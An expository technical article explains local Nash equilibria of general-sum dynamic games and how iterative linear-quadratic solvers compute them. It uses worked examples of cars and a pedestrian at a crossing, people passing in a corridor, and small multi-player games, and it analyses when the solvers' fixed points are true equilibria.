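# Finding local Nash equilibria of general-sum dynamic games with iterative solvers, and checking that they converge

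## What is a local Nash equilibrium of a dynamic game?

A dynamic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, who act over time on a shared system. Each player controls part of the system and has its own cost, which depends on what every player does. In a zero-sum game, two players' costs are exact opposites, so one gains what the other loses. The theory began with games of this kind, in Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit and evasion. In a general-sum game, which A. W. Starr and Y.-C. Ho formulated in 1969, the costs need not be opposites, so the players' interests may conflict in some respects and coincide in others. *Newton's Method and Differential Dynamic Programming for Unconstrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (Di and Lamperski, 2019) lists economics, active defence and the smart grid among the applications of dynamic games. Many recent numerical methods come from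 robotics, where a machine has to move among people and other machines that react to it.

The standard solution concept for a dynamic game is the Nash equilibrium (Nash, 1950), a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own strategy. Researchers can compute equilibria exactly only for special classes of dynamic games. For other games, they use iterative solvers, which start from a guess, solve a simpler game that approximates the original near that guess, and repeat. A solver may not converge, and if it does, the point it reaches may not be an equilibrium, so checking the result requires a precise definition of a local Nash equilibrium.

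### Two cars and a pedestrian at a crossing

*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two cars and a pedestrian want to get through an intersection, and their paths cross. A common engineering shortcut is for one car to predict what the other two will do and then plan around the prediction. But what the pedestrian does depends on what the car does, and a game models this dependence while the shortcut ignores it.

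The state of the game is the list of numbers that, together with the players' future actions, determines everything that happens next. The pedestrian has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. Each car has those four plus the angle of its front wheels, for a total of 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 numbers. The controls are what the players choose. The pedestrian picks a turning rate and an acceleration, and each driver picks an acceleration and the rate at which the front-wheel angle changes. The dynamics are the rules for how the state changes over time. A car's position moves along its heading θ at speed v, and the heading changes at the rate v·tan(φ)/L, where φ is the front-wheel angle and L is the distance between the axles. The game has a horizon of five seconds, divided into 50 steps of a tenth of a second.

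Each player's cost is a weighted sum of penalties. All three are penalized for large control inputs, for being far from their goal in the last part of the horizon, and for coming closer to another player than a set distance. The drivers are also penalized for straying from the lane center, crossing the lane boundary, departing from a reference speed, and violating speed bounds. The game is general-sum because nobody wants a collision, but each player would rather someone else swerved. In the solution that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues computed, the red car passes in front of the green one and then slows to let the pedestrian cross, while the green car swerves slightly.

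In discrete time, with N players and T steps, the game reads

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u₁(k), …, u_N(k)), for k = 0, …, T−1, with x(0) known,

Jᵢ = cᵢ(x(0), u(0)) + … + cᵢ(x(T−1), u(T−1)) + qᵢ(x(T)), for i = 1, …, N.

Here x(k) is the state at step k, uᵢ(k) is player i's control, u(k) contains all players' controls, cᵢ is player i's cost at each step, and qᵢ is player i's cost at the end. The starting state and the controls determine every later state, so we can treat each Jᵢ as a function of the controls alone.

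### Open-loop and feedback strategies

A player's strategy depends on what that player observes. *More Information is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two extremes. With open-loop information, a player observes only the starting state, so the strategy is a sequence of controls fixed in advance. At the crossing, each player's sequence has 100 numbers, two for each of the 50 steps, and the joint plan has 300. With feedback information, every player sees the full state at every step, and the strategy is a rule γᵢ(k, x) that gives player i's control at step k in state x.

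If the pedestrian stops halfway to pick something up, an open-loop driver carries on with the plan, whereas a feedback driver follows a rule that already specifies how to respond. The difference also changes how the players plan against each other. If the driver knows that the pedestrian's rule is to step back whenever a car keeps coming, the driver has more reason to keep going than against a pedestrian with a fixed plan. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) note in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* that feedback solutions can anticipate the other players' reactions, which open-loop ones cannot. In general-sum games, open-loop and feedback play often lead to quite different trajectories.

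### The inequalities

Write u*ᵢ for player i's control sequence in a candidate plan and u*₋ᵢ for everybody else's. The plan is a global (open-loop) Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

Jᵢ(u*ᵢ, u*₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, u*₋ᵢ) for all uᵢ.

It is a local Nash equilibrium if the same inequality holds for all uᵢ in some neighbourhood of u*ᵢ, and a strict one if the inequality is strict whenever uᵢ differs from u*ᵢ. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014) give this definition in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, and later solver papers cite it. The definition sets no minimum size for the neighbourhood, so a player at a local equilibrium may well prefer some distant action, as Fridovich-Keil (2024) explains in the graduate-level monograph *Smooth Game Theory*. For example, a driver behind a slow car may gain nothing from any small change of plan but still do better by overtaking.

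For feedback strategies the requirement is stronger, because the rules must be in equilibrium from every state and every step onwards, not only along the path the players actually take. Game theorists call this subgame perfection. The construction works backwards from the last step, where each player's cost-to-go, the cost it has yet to incur, is known for every state. One step earlier, each player's immediate cost plus its cost-to-go defines a one-shot game at each state. An equilibrium of that game gives the rule for that step and a new cost-to-go, and the process repeats one step earlier. In the local version, the one-shot inequalities need to hold only near the chosen controls.

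If all the other players follow fixed control sequences, a player gains nothing by observing the state, so every open-loop equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium when feedback rules are allowed. But Fridovich-Keil warns against calling it a feedback Nash equilibrium, because if the system leaves its path, the fixed sequences are generally no longer best responses to each other.

The definition changes when constraints link the players' choices. Suppose two cars must keep a minimum distance, whereas the crossing game only penalizes closeness. What one driver may do then depends on where the other is. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, write Ωᵢ(u₋ᵢ) for the set of controls open to player i given the others' choices. A local generalized Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequality above for all uᵢ that lie both near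 u*ᵢ and in Ωᵢ(u*₋ᵢ). Such games can have many equilibria. If two people each minimize half the square of their own sideways offset, a or b, and the rule is a − b ≥ 1, then (1, 0), (0, −1) and every split in between are generalized equilibria. In each of them, the rule stops anyone off-centre from moving back towards the middle, and the definition does not favour the even split.

Numerical answers are never exact, so one more relaxation is useful. A plan is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone:

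Jᵢ(u*ᵢ, u*₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, u*₋ᵢ) + ε.

Di and Lamperski prove that their two methods give an exact open-loop equilibrium. For feedback strategies, they prove only that the methods give a local O(ε²)-Nash equilibrium, in which a player can gain at most a constant times ε² by deviating, where ε is a small number.

### Why solvers look for local equilibria

In continuous time, a system of partial differential equations, the coupled Hamilton-Jacobi equations, characterises a global feedback equilibrium. Its solution gives each player a value function, which assigns to every time and state the player's remaining cost. The equations are coupled because each player's value depends on the strategies that all the others derive from their own value functions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that the time and memory needed to solve the system numerically grow exponentially with the dimension of the state.

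For the crossing, storing the value functions on a grid with only ten points along each of the 14 state dimensions would take 10¹⁴ grid points. At eight bytes a number, that is about 800 terabytes per player for a single instant. One more car adds five dimensions and multiplies the figure by 100,000. The backward recursion in discrete time has the same problem, since it needs the solution of a one-shot game at every state.

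Open-loop strategies avoid the grid, but finding an equilibrium is still hard. With the others' plans held fixed, each player at the crossing must minimise a non-convex cost over 100 variables, and that cost may have many local minima. Even checking a proposed equilibrium means comparing each player's plan with every alternative. Ratliff and colleagues regard that task as generally intractable, whereas a local test needs only the costs and their derivatives at a single point. In a game with one player, a local equilibrium is just a local minimum, which is what most nonlinear optimisation finds. In a monograph, Fridovich-Keil advises against using local equilibria in any safety-critical application without further structure and analysis.

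### Slope and curvature

For a local equilibrium without constraints, the tests come straight from calculus. Take player i's own gradient, the vector of derivatives of Jᵢ with respect to player i's own controls. If it is not zero, player i can take a small step against it and lower Jᵢ while everyone else stays put, so the plan is not an equilibrium. Hence at any interior local equilibrium

∂Jᵢ/∂uᵢ = 0 for every player i.

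A plan that meets this condition is a stationary point. The condition does not involve the derivatives of player i's cost with respect to the *other* players' controls, so these need not be zero. For example, the pedestrian's cost would usually fall if the red car braked harder, but the pedestrian does not control the car.

In a dynamic game one computes the own gradient with a sweep in each direction. The forward sweep runs the dynamics to get the states. The backward sweep computes for each player a vector pᵢ(k), the costate, which measures how the player's remaining cost responds to a small change of the state at step k:

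pᵢ(T) = ∂qᵢ/∂x, and pᵢ(k) = ∂cᵢ/∂x + (∂f/∂x)ᵀ pᵢ(k+1).

The slope of player i's total cost with respect to its control at step k is then ∂cᵢ/∂uᵢ + (∂f/∂uᵢ)ᵀ pᵢ(k+1). The first term is the direct effect on this step's cost, and the second is the indirect effect through the next state. For the open-loop crossing game, setting all the slopes to zero gives 300 equations in 300 unknowns. Gupta and colleagues' feedback conditions include an extra term in the backward sweep for how the other players' rules respond to a change of state.

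Zero slope is not enough, because a player's cost also has zero slope at a maximum. The next test uses player i's own-curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of Jᵢ with respect to that player's own controls. Ratliff and colleagues prove that at a local Nash equilibrium this matrix is positive semidefinite for every player, so no player's cost curves downward in any direction open to that player. They also prove that if all the slopes are zero and every player's matrix is positive definite, so that each cost curves strictly upward in every such direction, the plan is a strict local Nash equilibrium. The proof uses a Taylor expansion for one player at a time. When the slope is zero, a nonzero second-order term determines the sign of small changes in cost.

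The two statements leave open the case where the curvature is exactly zero in some direction. For example, u⁴ and −u⁴ both have zero second derivative at u = 0, but the first has a minimum there and the second has a maximum. The theorem also assumes that the costs are twice differentiable. The proximity penalty at the crossing is (d₀ − r)² when the distance r is below d₀ and zero otherwise, so its second derivative jumps at r = d₀. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a plan in which two players are exactly d₀ apart.

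Positive own-curvature for both players does not make an equilibrium isolated. Ratliff and colleagues illustrate this with Betty and Sue, who heat adjoining rooms and have the costs J₁ = u₁²/2 − u₁u₂ and J₂ = u₂²/2 − u₁u₂. Each player's best reply is to copy the other, so every point with u₁ = u₂ is a global equilibrium, although each player's own-curvature is 1 everywhere. If the coupling term in Betty's cost is multiplied by any number other than 1, only (0, 0) is an equilibrium. A game may also have no equilibrium at all. Suppose one player has cost (u₁ − u₂)² and the other has cost −(u₁ − u₂)². The first wants to match the second, but the second wants to differ and has own-curvature −2 everywhere, so the second player's cost has no local minimum.

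### Two people in a corridor

A game with just two variables shows how slope and curvature work together. Two people walk towards each other along a corridor, and each chooses a sideways offset from the centre line, a for the first and b for the second, measured towards the same wall. Their costs are

J₁ = a²/2 + 2exp(−(a−b)²/2) and J₂ = b²/2 + 2exp(−(a−b)²/2).

The first term penalizes leaving the middle. The second penalizes being close, which equals 2 when the two are on a collision course and shrinks as the gap widens. This dynamic game has a single step, so open-loop and feedback strategies are the same.

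The own-slopes are

∂J₁/∂a = a − 2(a−b)exp(−(a−b)²/2) and ∂J₂/∂b = b + 2(a−b)exp(−(a−b)²/2).

The two slopes add up to a + b, which is zero at every stationary point, so b = −a. Substituting this into the first slope gives a(1 − 4exp(−2a²)) = 0, so either a = 0 or exp(−2a²) = 1/4. The second case gives a² = ln 2, or a ≈ ±0.833. Each player's own-curvature is 1 + 2((a−b)² − 1)exp(−(a−b)²/2).

| Stationary point (a, b) | Own-curvature, each player | Cost to each player | Kind of point |
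|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 2 | Local maximum of each player's own cost |
| (0.833, −0.833) | 1.89 | 0.85 | Strict local Nash equilibrium |
| (−0.833, 0.833) | 1.89 | 0.85 | Strict local Nash equilibrium |

At (0, 0) both people walk straight at each other. Each person's cost has zero slope there because a small nudge to the left or right lowers it by the same amount. If the first person alone shifts by 0.1, their cost drops from 2 to about 1.995, and their best solo move, to an offset of about 1.18, lowers it to 1.69. A solver that tests only for zero slopes would wrongly accept (0, 0) as a solution.

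The other two points are "pass left" and "pass right". They are also global equilibria in this game, because with the second person at −0.833, the first person's cost has only one local minimum, at 0.833. In other games, a local equilibrium may not be global. For example, if the wall had an alcove at an offset of 5 where the first person's cost dropped to 0.3, (0.833, −0.833) would still be a local equilibrium but not a global one.

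If a solver stops slightly early, at (0.8, −0.8), neither person can gain more than about 0.002 by deviating alone, so the point is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of about 0.002. At (0, 0), ε is 0.31.

Awkward points like the middle one in the toy corridor game can also arise without the exponential. In the crossing game, the proximity penalty is (d₀ − r)². If one player moves at right angles to the line joining the two players, the curvature of the penalty in that direction is −2(d₀ − r)/r, which is negative whenever the penalty is active and large in magnitude when the players are close. Any game whose players push each other away contains terms like this. The total own-curvature stays positive only if other terms, such as lane keeping and control effort, add enough positive curvature to outweigh them.

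The costs also don't determine which of the two good answers to pick. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) describes the same ambiguity for a robot among pedestrians, where each pair has to settle on a side for passing, and points out that players who aim at different equilibria can all end up with high costs. In the corridor, if the first person plays their part of "pass left" and the second plays theirs of "pass right", both step to 0.833 and meet there, at a cost of 2.35 each, which is worse than if neither had moved.

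## How does an iterative linear-quadratic game solver work?

A linear-quadratic (LQ) game has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and a backward recursion finds its feedback equilibrium without a grid. The crossing is not an LQ game, because cars turn and the proximity penalties switch on and off, but an LQ game approximates it fairly well near any one plan. An iterative LQ solver builds that approximation, solves it exactly, moves the plan towards the solution, and repeats from the new plan. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published a version for general-sum games with any number of players in 2019, and researchers were still building on it in 2026.

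### Earlier methods for one player and for two opponents

The single-player version of the loop is the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, or ILQR. *Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator Design for Nonlinear Biological Movement Systems* (Li and Todorov, 2004) used it to compute reaching movements for a model arm with two joints, six muscle groups and ten state variables. The method starts from zero muscle input, simulates the arm, linearises its dynamics around the resulting motion, solves a one-player LQ problem for the best correction to the controls, and repeats. ILQR took 6.6 seconds, while the fastest of three older methods took 70 seconds and reached a worse objective value. Another of the older methods, differential dynamic programming, also keeps second-order terms of the dynamics and took 185 seconds.

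In an ordinary LQ problem, the best control is a gain times the state. Li and Todorov's correction also has a constant part, because the current motion isn't optimal and the controls need changing even when the arm follows that motion exactly. The game solver's correction has a constant part too.

Around 2000, engineers applied the loop to two-player zero-sum games, which have only one payoff to approximate, and tested it on simulated air combat. At each pass, the solver added a small multiple of the LQ game's solution to the current plan. A successor also kept the second-order terms of the dynamics by moving them into the payoff, and it converged much faster in experiments. Tanikawa, Mukai and Xu (2012), in *Local Convergence of the Sequential Quadratic Method for Differential Games*, proved that it converges from starting points close enough to a solution.

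Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, tried to extend differential dynamic programming to general-sum games by expanding each player's cost-to-go to second order around a trajectory. At an equilibrium, player i's cost has zero slope in its own control but usually not in player j's, so any curvature in player j's control rule changes player i's cost-to-go at second order. That curvature depends on third derivatives of player j's cost-to-go, whose equations contain fourth derivatives, and so on indefinitely. The problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, where the slope in the opponent's control is also zero, or in LQ games, where the control rules are linear. For other games, Starr judged that the prospects "appear rather poor".

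Iterative LQ solvers leave these terms out, which is one reason the point they converge to may not be an equilibrium of the original game. A related method fits quadratics to the players' value functions. *Differential Dynamic Programming for Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2018) describes this method for general-sum games in discrete time, where it solves a small static game at each step.

### One pass through the loop

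The solver of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues needs a starting state and a feedback strategy for each player, and all the strategies can start at zero. It simulates the true nonlinear dynamics under these strategies to get a trajectory of states x̂(k) and controls û(k). For the crossing, the trajectory has 51 states of 14 numbers each and 300 control values.

Next it linearises the dynamics around this trajectory. Write δx for the difference between a state and x̂ at the same step, and δuᵢ for the difference between player i's control and ûᵢ. Then

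δx(k+1) ≈ A(k) δx(k) + B₁(k) δu₁(k) + … + B_N(k) δu_N(k),

where A and the Bᵢ are matrices of first derivatives of f. One entry of A, for example, records that a car at 10 m/s moves an extra centimetre sideways in a tenth of a second if its heading is off by a hundredth of a radian.

The solver then replaces each player's cost at each step with a quadratic that has the same value and the same first and second derivatives. *iLQGames.jl* (2020), a package for the programming language Julia, computes these derivatives by automatic differentiation. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues drop the mixed second derivatives between states and controls because they seldom matter in practical costs. They do matter when a driver's cost penalizes sideways acceleration, which depends on both speed and steering. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban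 Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps them for that reason, in a game with costs fitted to recorded traffic in Washington, D.C.

Proximity penalties cause more trouble here because they curve downwards in some directions, and the LQ game may then have no sensible solution. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the curvature matrices. Khakpour and colleagues also use the Gauss-Newton approximation, which treats a penalty as a function of a residual and keeps only the curvature of that outer function. For the crossing's penalty (d₀ − r)², this would remove the term −2(d₀ − r)/r, which makes the curvature negative. The slopes of the costs stay exact, but the approximation can still change the point the solver converges to, because the curvatures help determine how strongly each player expects the others to react to a change of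 state.

Solving the LQ game gives each player a gain matrix Pᵢ(k) and a constant vector αᵢ(k) for every step, and with them a new rule:

γᵢ(k, x) = ûᵢ(k) − Pᵢ(k)(x − x̂(k)) − η αᵢ(k).

With η = 1, the new rules are the exact equilibrium of the LQ game. With η = 0, the state stays on x̂ and the players repeat their old controls. The solver picks a value in between, simulates the new rules, and starts again from the result, until the trajectory stops changing. All the αᵢ are then zero, since any nonzero constant would shift the trajectory again.

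The solver computes all the players' corrections in one calculation. In iterative best response, a common alternative, each player in turn solves its own control problem while the others' plans stay fixed.

The loop doesn't depend on the details of the game inside it. *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (2026) uses it for robots that have to estimate the state from noisy observations. The inner calculation alternates between updating the robots' feedback rules and their estimators, while the outer loop still linearises, solves and simulates.

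### The backward recursion

Each pass solves an LQ game by working backwards from the last step. Suppose player i's cost-to-go from step k+1 is already known and has the form ½ δxᵀZᵢδx + ζᵢᵀδx plus a constant. At the final time this is just the quadratic fit to the terminal cost. At step k, let player i's fitted cost be ½ δxᵀQᵢδx + lᵢᵀδx + ½ δuᵢᵀRᵢδuᵢ + rᵢᵀδuᵢ. (Terms in the other players' controls would only change the cost-to-go formulas below.) Player i's total cost has zero slope in its own control when

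Rᵢδuᵢ + rᵢ + Bᵢᵀ(Zᵢ δx(k+1) + ζᵢ) = 0.

The next state δx(k+1) contains everybody's controls, so no player can solve its equation alone. Now put in the rules δuⱼ = −Pⱼδx − αⱼ for all the players. The equation has to hold at every state, so the part multiplying δx and the constant part must each balance:

RᵢPᵢ + BᵢᵀZᵢ(B₁P₁ + … + B_N P_N) = BᵢᵀZᵢA,

Rᵢαᵢ + BᵢᵀZᵢ(B₁α₁ + … + B_N α_N) = Bᵢᵀζᵢ + rᵢ.

Stacking these over the players gives one linear system per time step. For the crossing it has only six rows, one for each control. With the gains in hand, let F = A − ΣBⱼPⱼ and β = −ΣBⱼαⱼ, so that the next state is Fδx + β. The cost-to-go one step earlier is then

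Zᵢ(k) = Qᵢ + PᵢᵀRᵢPᵢ + FᵀZᵢ(k+1)F,

ζᵢ(k) = lᵢ + Pᵢᵀ(Rᵢαᵢ − rᵢ) + Fᵀ(ζᵢ(k+1) + Zᵢ(k+1)β),

and the process repeats. The matrix F includes everyone's gains, so each player's cost-to-go already allows for how the others will respond to a change of state. This is what makes it a feedback solution. With a single player, the formulas reduce to the Riccati recursion of ordinary optimal control.

In the single-player problem, the matrix to invert, R + BᵀZB, is always invertible when R is positive definite and Z is positive semidefinite. In a game, the stacked matrix isn't guaranteed to be invertible. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, state that a finite-horizon LQ game has a unique feedback equilibrium exactly when the stacked system has a unique solution at every step, and that no known condition on the game's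 matrices guarantees this in advance. A solver therefore has to check for it while running. Khakpour and colleagues check at each step that the curvature in each player's own controls is positive, and if the stacked matrix is close to singular, they add to its diagonal and solve again.

### Two players, two steps

Suppose two players push the same quantity x towards zero, with

x(k+1) = x(k) + u₁(k) + u₂(k), for k = 0 and 1.

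Player i minimizes half the sum of qᵢx² over the two later states and its own uᵢ² over both steps. With q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 2, player 2 cares more about bringing x to zero.

At the last step the cost-to-go weights are Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = 2, and the stacked system is

2P₁ + P₂ = 1 and 2P₁ + 3P₂ = 2,

which gives P₁ = 0.25 and P₂ = 0.5. Together the players remove three quarters of whatever x they face, so F = 0.25. Player 1's weight one step earlier is its direct weight of 1, plus 0.25² = 0.0625 for its own push and another 0.0625 for the x that remains, or 1.125 in all. For player 2 the sum is 2 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 2.375. At the first step the system becomes

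2.125P₁ + 1.125P₂ = 1.125 and 2.375P₁ + 3.375P₂ = 2.375,

so P₁ = 0.25 again and P₂ ≈ 0.528.

| Step | Z₁ at the next state | Z₂ at the next state | Gain P₁ | Gain P₂ | Share of x left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (last) | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| k = 0 (first) | 1.125 | 2.375 | 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.222 |

If player 2 were absent at the last step, player 1 would have to halve x by itself, and its weight one step earlier would be 1.5. The weight is only 1.125 because player 1 expects player 2's help, and this lower weight leads player 1 to push less at the first step.

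Starting from x(0) = 18, player 1 pushes by −4.5 and player 2 by −9.5, which brings x to 4. They then push by −1 and −2, which brings x to 1. Player 1's total cost is 19.125 and player 2's is 64.125. To check player 1's first push, we can hold player 2's rules fixed and change the push to −5 or −4. Even if player 1 then plays its best reply at the second step, its cost rises to 19.39 in both cases.

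The calculation above measured x from the target, so the constants αᵢ were zero. An iterative solver measures x from its current trajectory instead. If it starts with both players doing nothing, x stays at 18, and the recursion gives the same gains as before. The two players' constants are now 4.5 and 9.5 at the first step, and 4.5 and 9 at the second. The first player's rule at the second step is −0.25(x − 18) − 4.5, which gives −1 at x = 4, as before. One full pass solves this game because the game is already LQ.

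Adding more steps at the start changes the gains little, and they settle at about 0.247 and 0.531. With one player, the recursion always settles like this under standard assumptions, and the terminal cost only affects the last few steps. In simulations of games, Salizzoni and colleagues find that the recursion can also cycle forever or stay bounded without settling, and that the terminal costs can determine which of several equilibria it approaches.

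### Why the full step often diverges

In the two-step game, η = 0.1 makes the first pushes −0.45 and −0.95, and x goes from 18 to 16.6 and then 16.3, instead of to 4 and then 1. The changes from the old trajectory, −1.4 and −1.7, are exactly a tenth of the full changes. This holds for any LQ game because the gains act on deviations from the old trajectory, so scaling only the constants by η scales the whole change of trajectory by η.

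In a nonlinear game, the approximation may not hold at the new trajectory if this change is large. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that the full step often made their algorithm diverge, because it led too far from the trajectory around which they had built the LQ game. If a car drives at 10 m/s for two seconds on a fixed heading one radian from straight ahead, a model linearised around straight ahead puts it 20 m to the side and 20 m ahead. The car actually ends up 16.8 m to the side and 10.8 m ahead. For a turn of 0.1 radian, the two positions agree to about 10 cm.

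The quadratic approximation of the costs can be misleading in the same way, even if the dynamics are linear. Consider a one-step game with two players, dynamics y = 3 + u₁ + u₂, and costs qᵢ√(1 + y²) + 0.05uᵢ², where the weights qᵢ are again 1 and 2. Both costs are convex, and the only equilibrium has y ≈ 0.097. But √(1 + y²) is nearly a straight line far from zero, so the parabola fitted at y = 3 is very flat and has its minimum at −27. Starting from zero controls, full steps take y from 3 to −11.6, then to 32.1, −26.9 and 32.9, and then it keeps jumping between about −27 and 33. With η = 0.1, y falls steadily and is within 0.01 of the equilibrium after about 40 iterations.

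Small steps slow convergence, however. In a game that is already LQ, each pass closes a fraction η of the remaining gap. With η = 0.01, which Fridovich-Keil and colleagues say typically works, halving the gap takes 69 passes. ILQR can choose η by checking that the cost goes down, but in a game a step can lower one player's cost while raising another's, so game solvers need other rules.

### What an iteration costs

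For N players and an n-dimensional state, linearising the dynamics at each time step takes on the order of n² derivatives, and approximating the players' costs as quadratics takes on the order of N·n². Solving the LQ game takes the most computation, up to N³n³ operations per time step, compared with n³ for ILQR. For the crossing, where N = 3 and n = 14, N³n³ is about 74,000, or 27 times the single-player figure. Total computation grows only linearly with the number of time steps.

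A new player usually adds state variables, so N and n rise together. One more car at the crossing makes N = 4 and n = 19, which multiplies the bound by about six, compared with a factor of 100,000 for a grid of value functions.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solved the crossing game in less than a quarter of a second on one thread of a 2017 laptop, starting from zero, and each iteration took less than 8 milliseconds. They measured that total on one game, and it depends on the number of iterations, which has no known bound. Khakpour and colleagues, who use more elaborate cost functions, report 2.1 seconds for a typical interaction at an intersection.

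### A variant for cars and unicycles

For some vehicles, a change of variables gets rid of the error in the linearised dynamics altogether. Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019), in *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*, explain it with a unicycle, the same model as the pedestrian at the crossing, with heading θ, speed v, turning rate ω and acceleration a. Instead of ω and a, let the player choose z_x and z_y, the two components of the acceleration of the position, and convert them by

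ω = (z_y cos θ − z_x sin θ)/v and a = z_x cos θ + z_y sin θ.

In the new variables, the state is the position and its velocity, and the dynamics are just that the second derivative of the position equals z. These dynamics are linear everywhere, so the solver never needs to linearise again, and a large step is as consistent with them as a small one. Systems that can be converted this way are called feedback linearisable and include common models of cars and quadcopters.

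The nonlinearity moves into the costs, which the solver has to rewrite in the new variables. A penalty (v − v̄)² for deviating from a reference speed v̄ was a parabola in the original variables, but v is now the length of the velocity vector, so the penalty has a kink at v = 0. The conversion also fails at v = 0, where the formula for ω divides by zero, so the costs must keep the players from stopping. Since the rewritten costs can curve sharply, the solver still shrinks η until the new trajectory is within a set distance ε of the old one.

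Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin compared the two solvers on an intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, using 324 combinations of the initial η and ε. They counted a run as successful if its final trajectory was close to a reference solution. The variant succeeded much more often, and its successful runs averaged 0.40 seconds, against 0.87 for the original. In a roundabout, where cars have to slow down, the rewritten speed penalty made the variant unstable. Replacing it with a penalty on distance from a point moving along the lane at the reference speed fixed this, and the variant again converged more often, in 0.28 seconds against 0.42. The same replacement worked for high-speed overtaking, although the variant was slightly slower there, at 0.51 seconds against 0.44.

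## Does an iterative linear-quadratic solver settle at a Nash equilibrium of the original game?

When an iterative LQ solver stops changing its strategies, it has found a feedback equilibrium of the last LQ game it built, but those strategies may not be an equilibrium of the original game. In an early version of their 2019 abstract, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues stated that a converged run returns a local Nash equilibrium. In the later version, they claim only that the strategies "qualitatively resemble local Nash equilibria", because the LQ approximation drops higher-order effects of one player's controls on another player's cost. These effects don't arise with a single player, and ILQR does converge to local minima.

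### What holds at a fixed point

A fixed point is a trajectory that another pass of the solver leaves unchanged. All the constants αᵢ(k) in the players' rules are zero there. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues state this as a lemma for any nonzero step size η.

The lemma assumes that the solver has reached a fixed point, so it gives no reason to expect the solver to reach one. The lemma also doesn't cover curvature. In the corridor game, for example, if both people start in the middle, all the slopes are zero, so the constants are zero on the first pass and the solver stops at (0, 0), where each person's cost is at a local maximum.

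To see what zero constants do imply, we can put them into the backward recursion, this time allowing costs that depend on the other players' controls. Let rᵢⱼ be the slope of player i's immediate cost in player j's control, and let

ψᵢⱼ(k) = rᵢⱼ + Bⱼᵀζᵢ(k+1),

which is the rate at which player i's total remaining cost changes with player j's control at step k. At a fixed point the recursion becomes

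ψᵢᵢ(k) = 0 and ζᵢ(k) = lᵢ + Aᵀζᵢ(k+1) − Σ Pⱼᵀψᵢⱼ(k), with the sum over the other players j.

Player i's own gain drops out because it multiplies ψᵢᵢ, which is zero. The other players' gains remain because their controls usually affect player i's cost. The slopes lᵢ and rᵢⱼ and the matrices A and Bⱼ are exact first derivatives of the original game, so only the other players' gains Pⱼ are approximate. With one player there are no such gains, so a crude approximation of the curvature does not move ILQR's stationary points. In a two-player zero-sum game, ψᵢⱼ is also zero for the opponent, so errors in the gains do not move the stationary points either.

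The same equations describe three kinds of solution, which differ only in the gains Pⱼ. Setting every Pⱼ to zero gives the open-loop conditions from the first section. Using the true slope of each player's equilibrium rule gives the feedback conditions. An iterative LQ solver instead uses the slope of the rule that solves the LQ game.

A fixed point therefore satisfies a weaker condition than a feedback equilibrium does. If the other players follow their final linear rules, no player can lower its cost to first order by slightly changing its own controls. If each player's cost also curves upward in its own controls, the strategies are a local Nash equilibrium from that one starting state. But they may not be subgame perfect, because the others' linear rules may no longer be good replies after a deviation.

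### Three players who move in turn

A small game shows how far off a fixed point can be. A number x starts at 15. Player 1 adds u to it, then player 2 adds v, so that x(1) = 15 + u and x(2) = x(1) + v. Player 3 then sees x(2) and picks a number w, and the game ends. The costs are

J₁ = ½u² + ½x(2)², J₂ = ½v² + ½w, and J₃ = ½(w − x(2)²)².

We solve the game backwards. Player 3 sets w = x(2)². Player 2 minimises ½v² + ½(x(1) + v)², which gives v = −x(1)/2, so player 2 halves the number player 1 leaves. Player 1 anticipates this, minimises ½u² + ½((15 + u)/2)² and chooses u = −3. The number goes from 15 to 12 to 6, and player 1's objective is 22.5.

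An iterative LQ solver that keeps all the second derivatives of the costs replaces player 3's rule with its tangent line at the current x̂(2). With this approximation, each unit of x(2) adds the same amount, x̂(2), to player 2's cost, so player 2's best choice is v = −x̂(2) whatever player 1 does. The solver then computes player 1's choice as if each unit of u changed x(2) by a full unit, when player 2 would actually offset half of that change.

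With full steps from zero controls, x(2) goes from 15 to 0, then 7.5, then 3.75, and eventually settles at 5, with u = v = −5. All the constants go to zero, as the lemma requires. Player 1's cost at this point is 25. If player 1 adds −3 instead and the others reply optimally, that cost falls to 22.5. If player 2 kept to v = −5 regardless, the same change would raise player 1's cost from 25 to 29. So the solver's answer is a Nash equilibrium against the linear rules it computed, but not a feedback equilibrium of the game.

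### Why solvers can't use the exact conditions

The solver needed the slope of player 2's rule, which depends on the curvature of player 3's rule. Laine and colleagues work out the general case, including games with constraints. Their exact first-order conditions for a feedback equilibrium contain the slopes of the other players' later rules. Finding each slope requires differentiating the conditions for the rest of the game, which already contain the slopes of still later rules, so second derivatives appear. The second derivatives of a rule in turn depend on the third derivatives of the rules after it, and so on. For a game with T steps, the conditions at the first step involve derivatives of order T.

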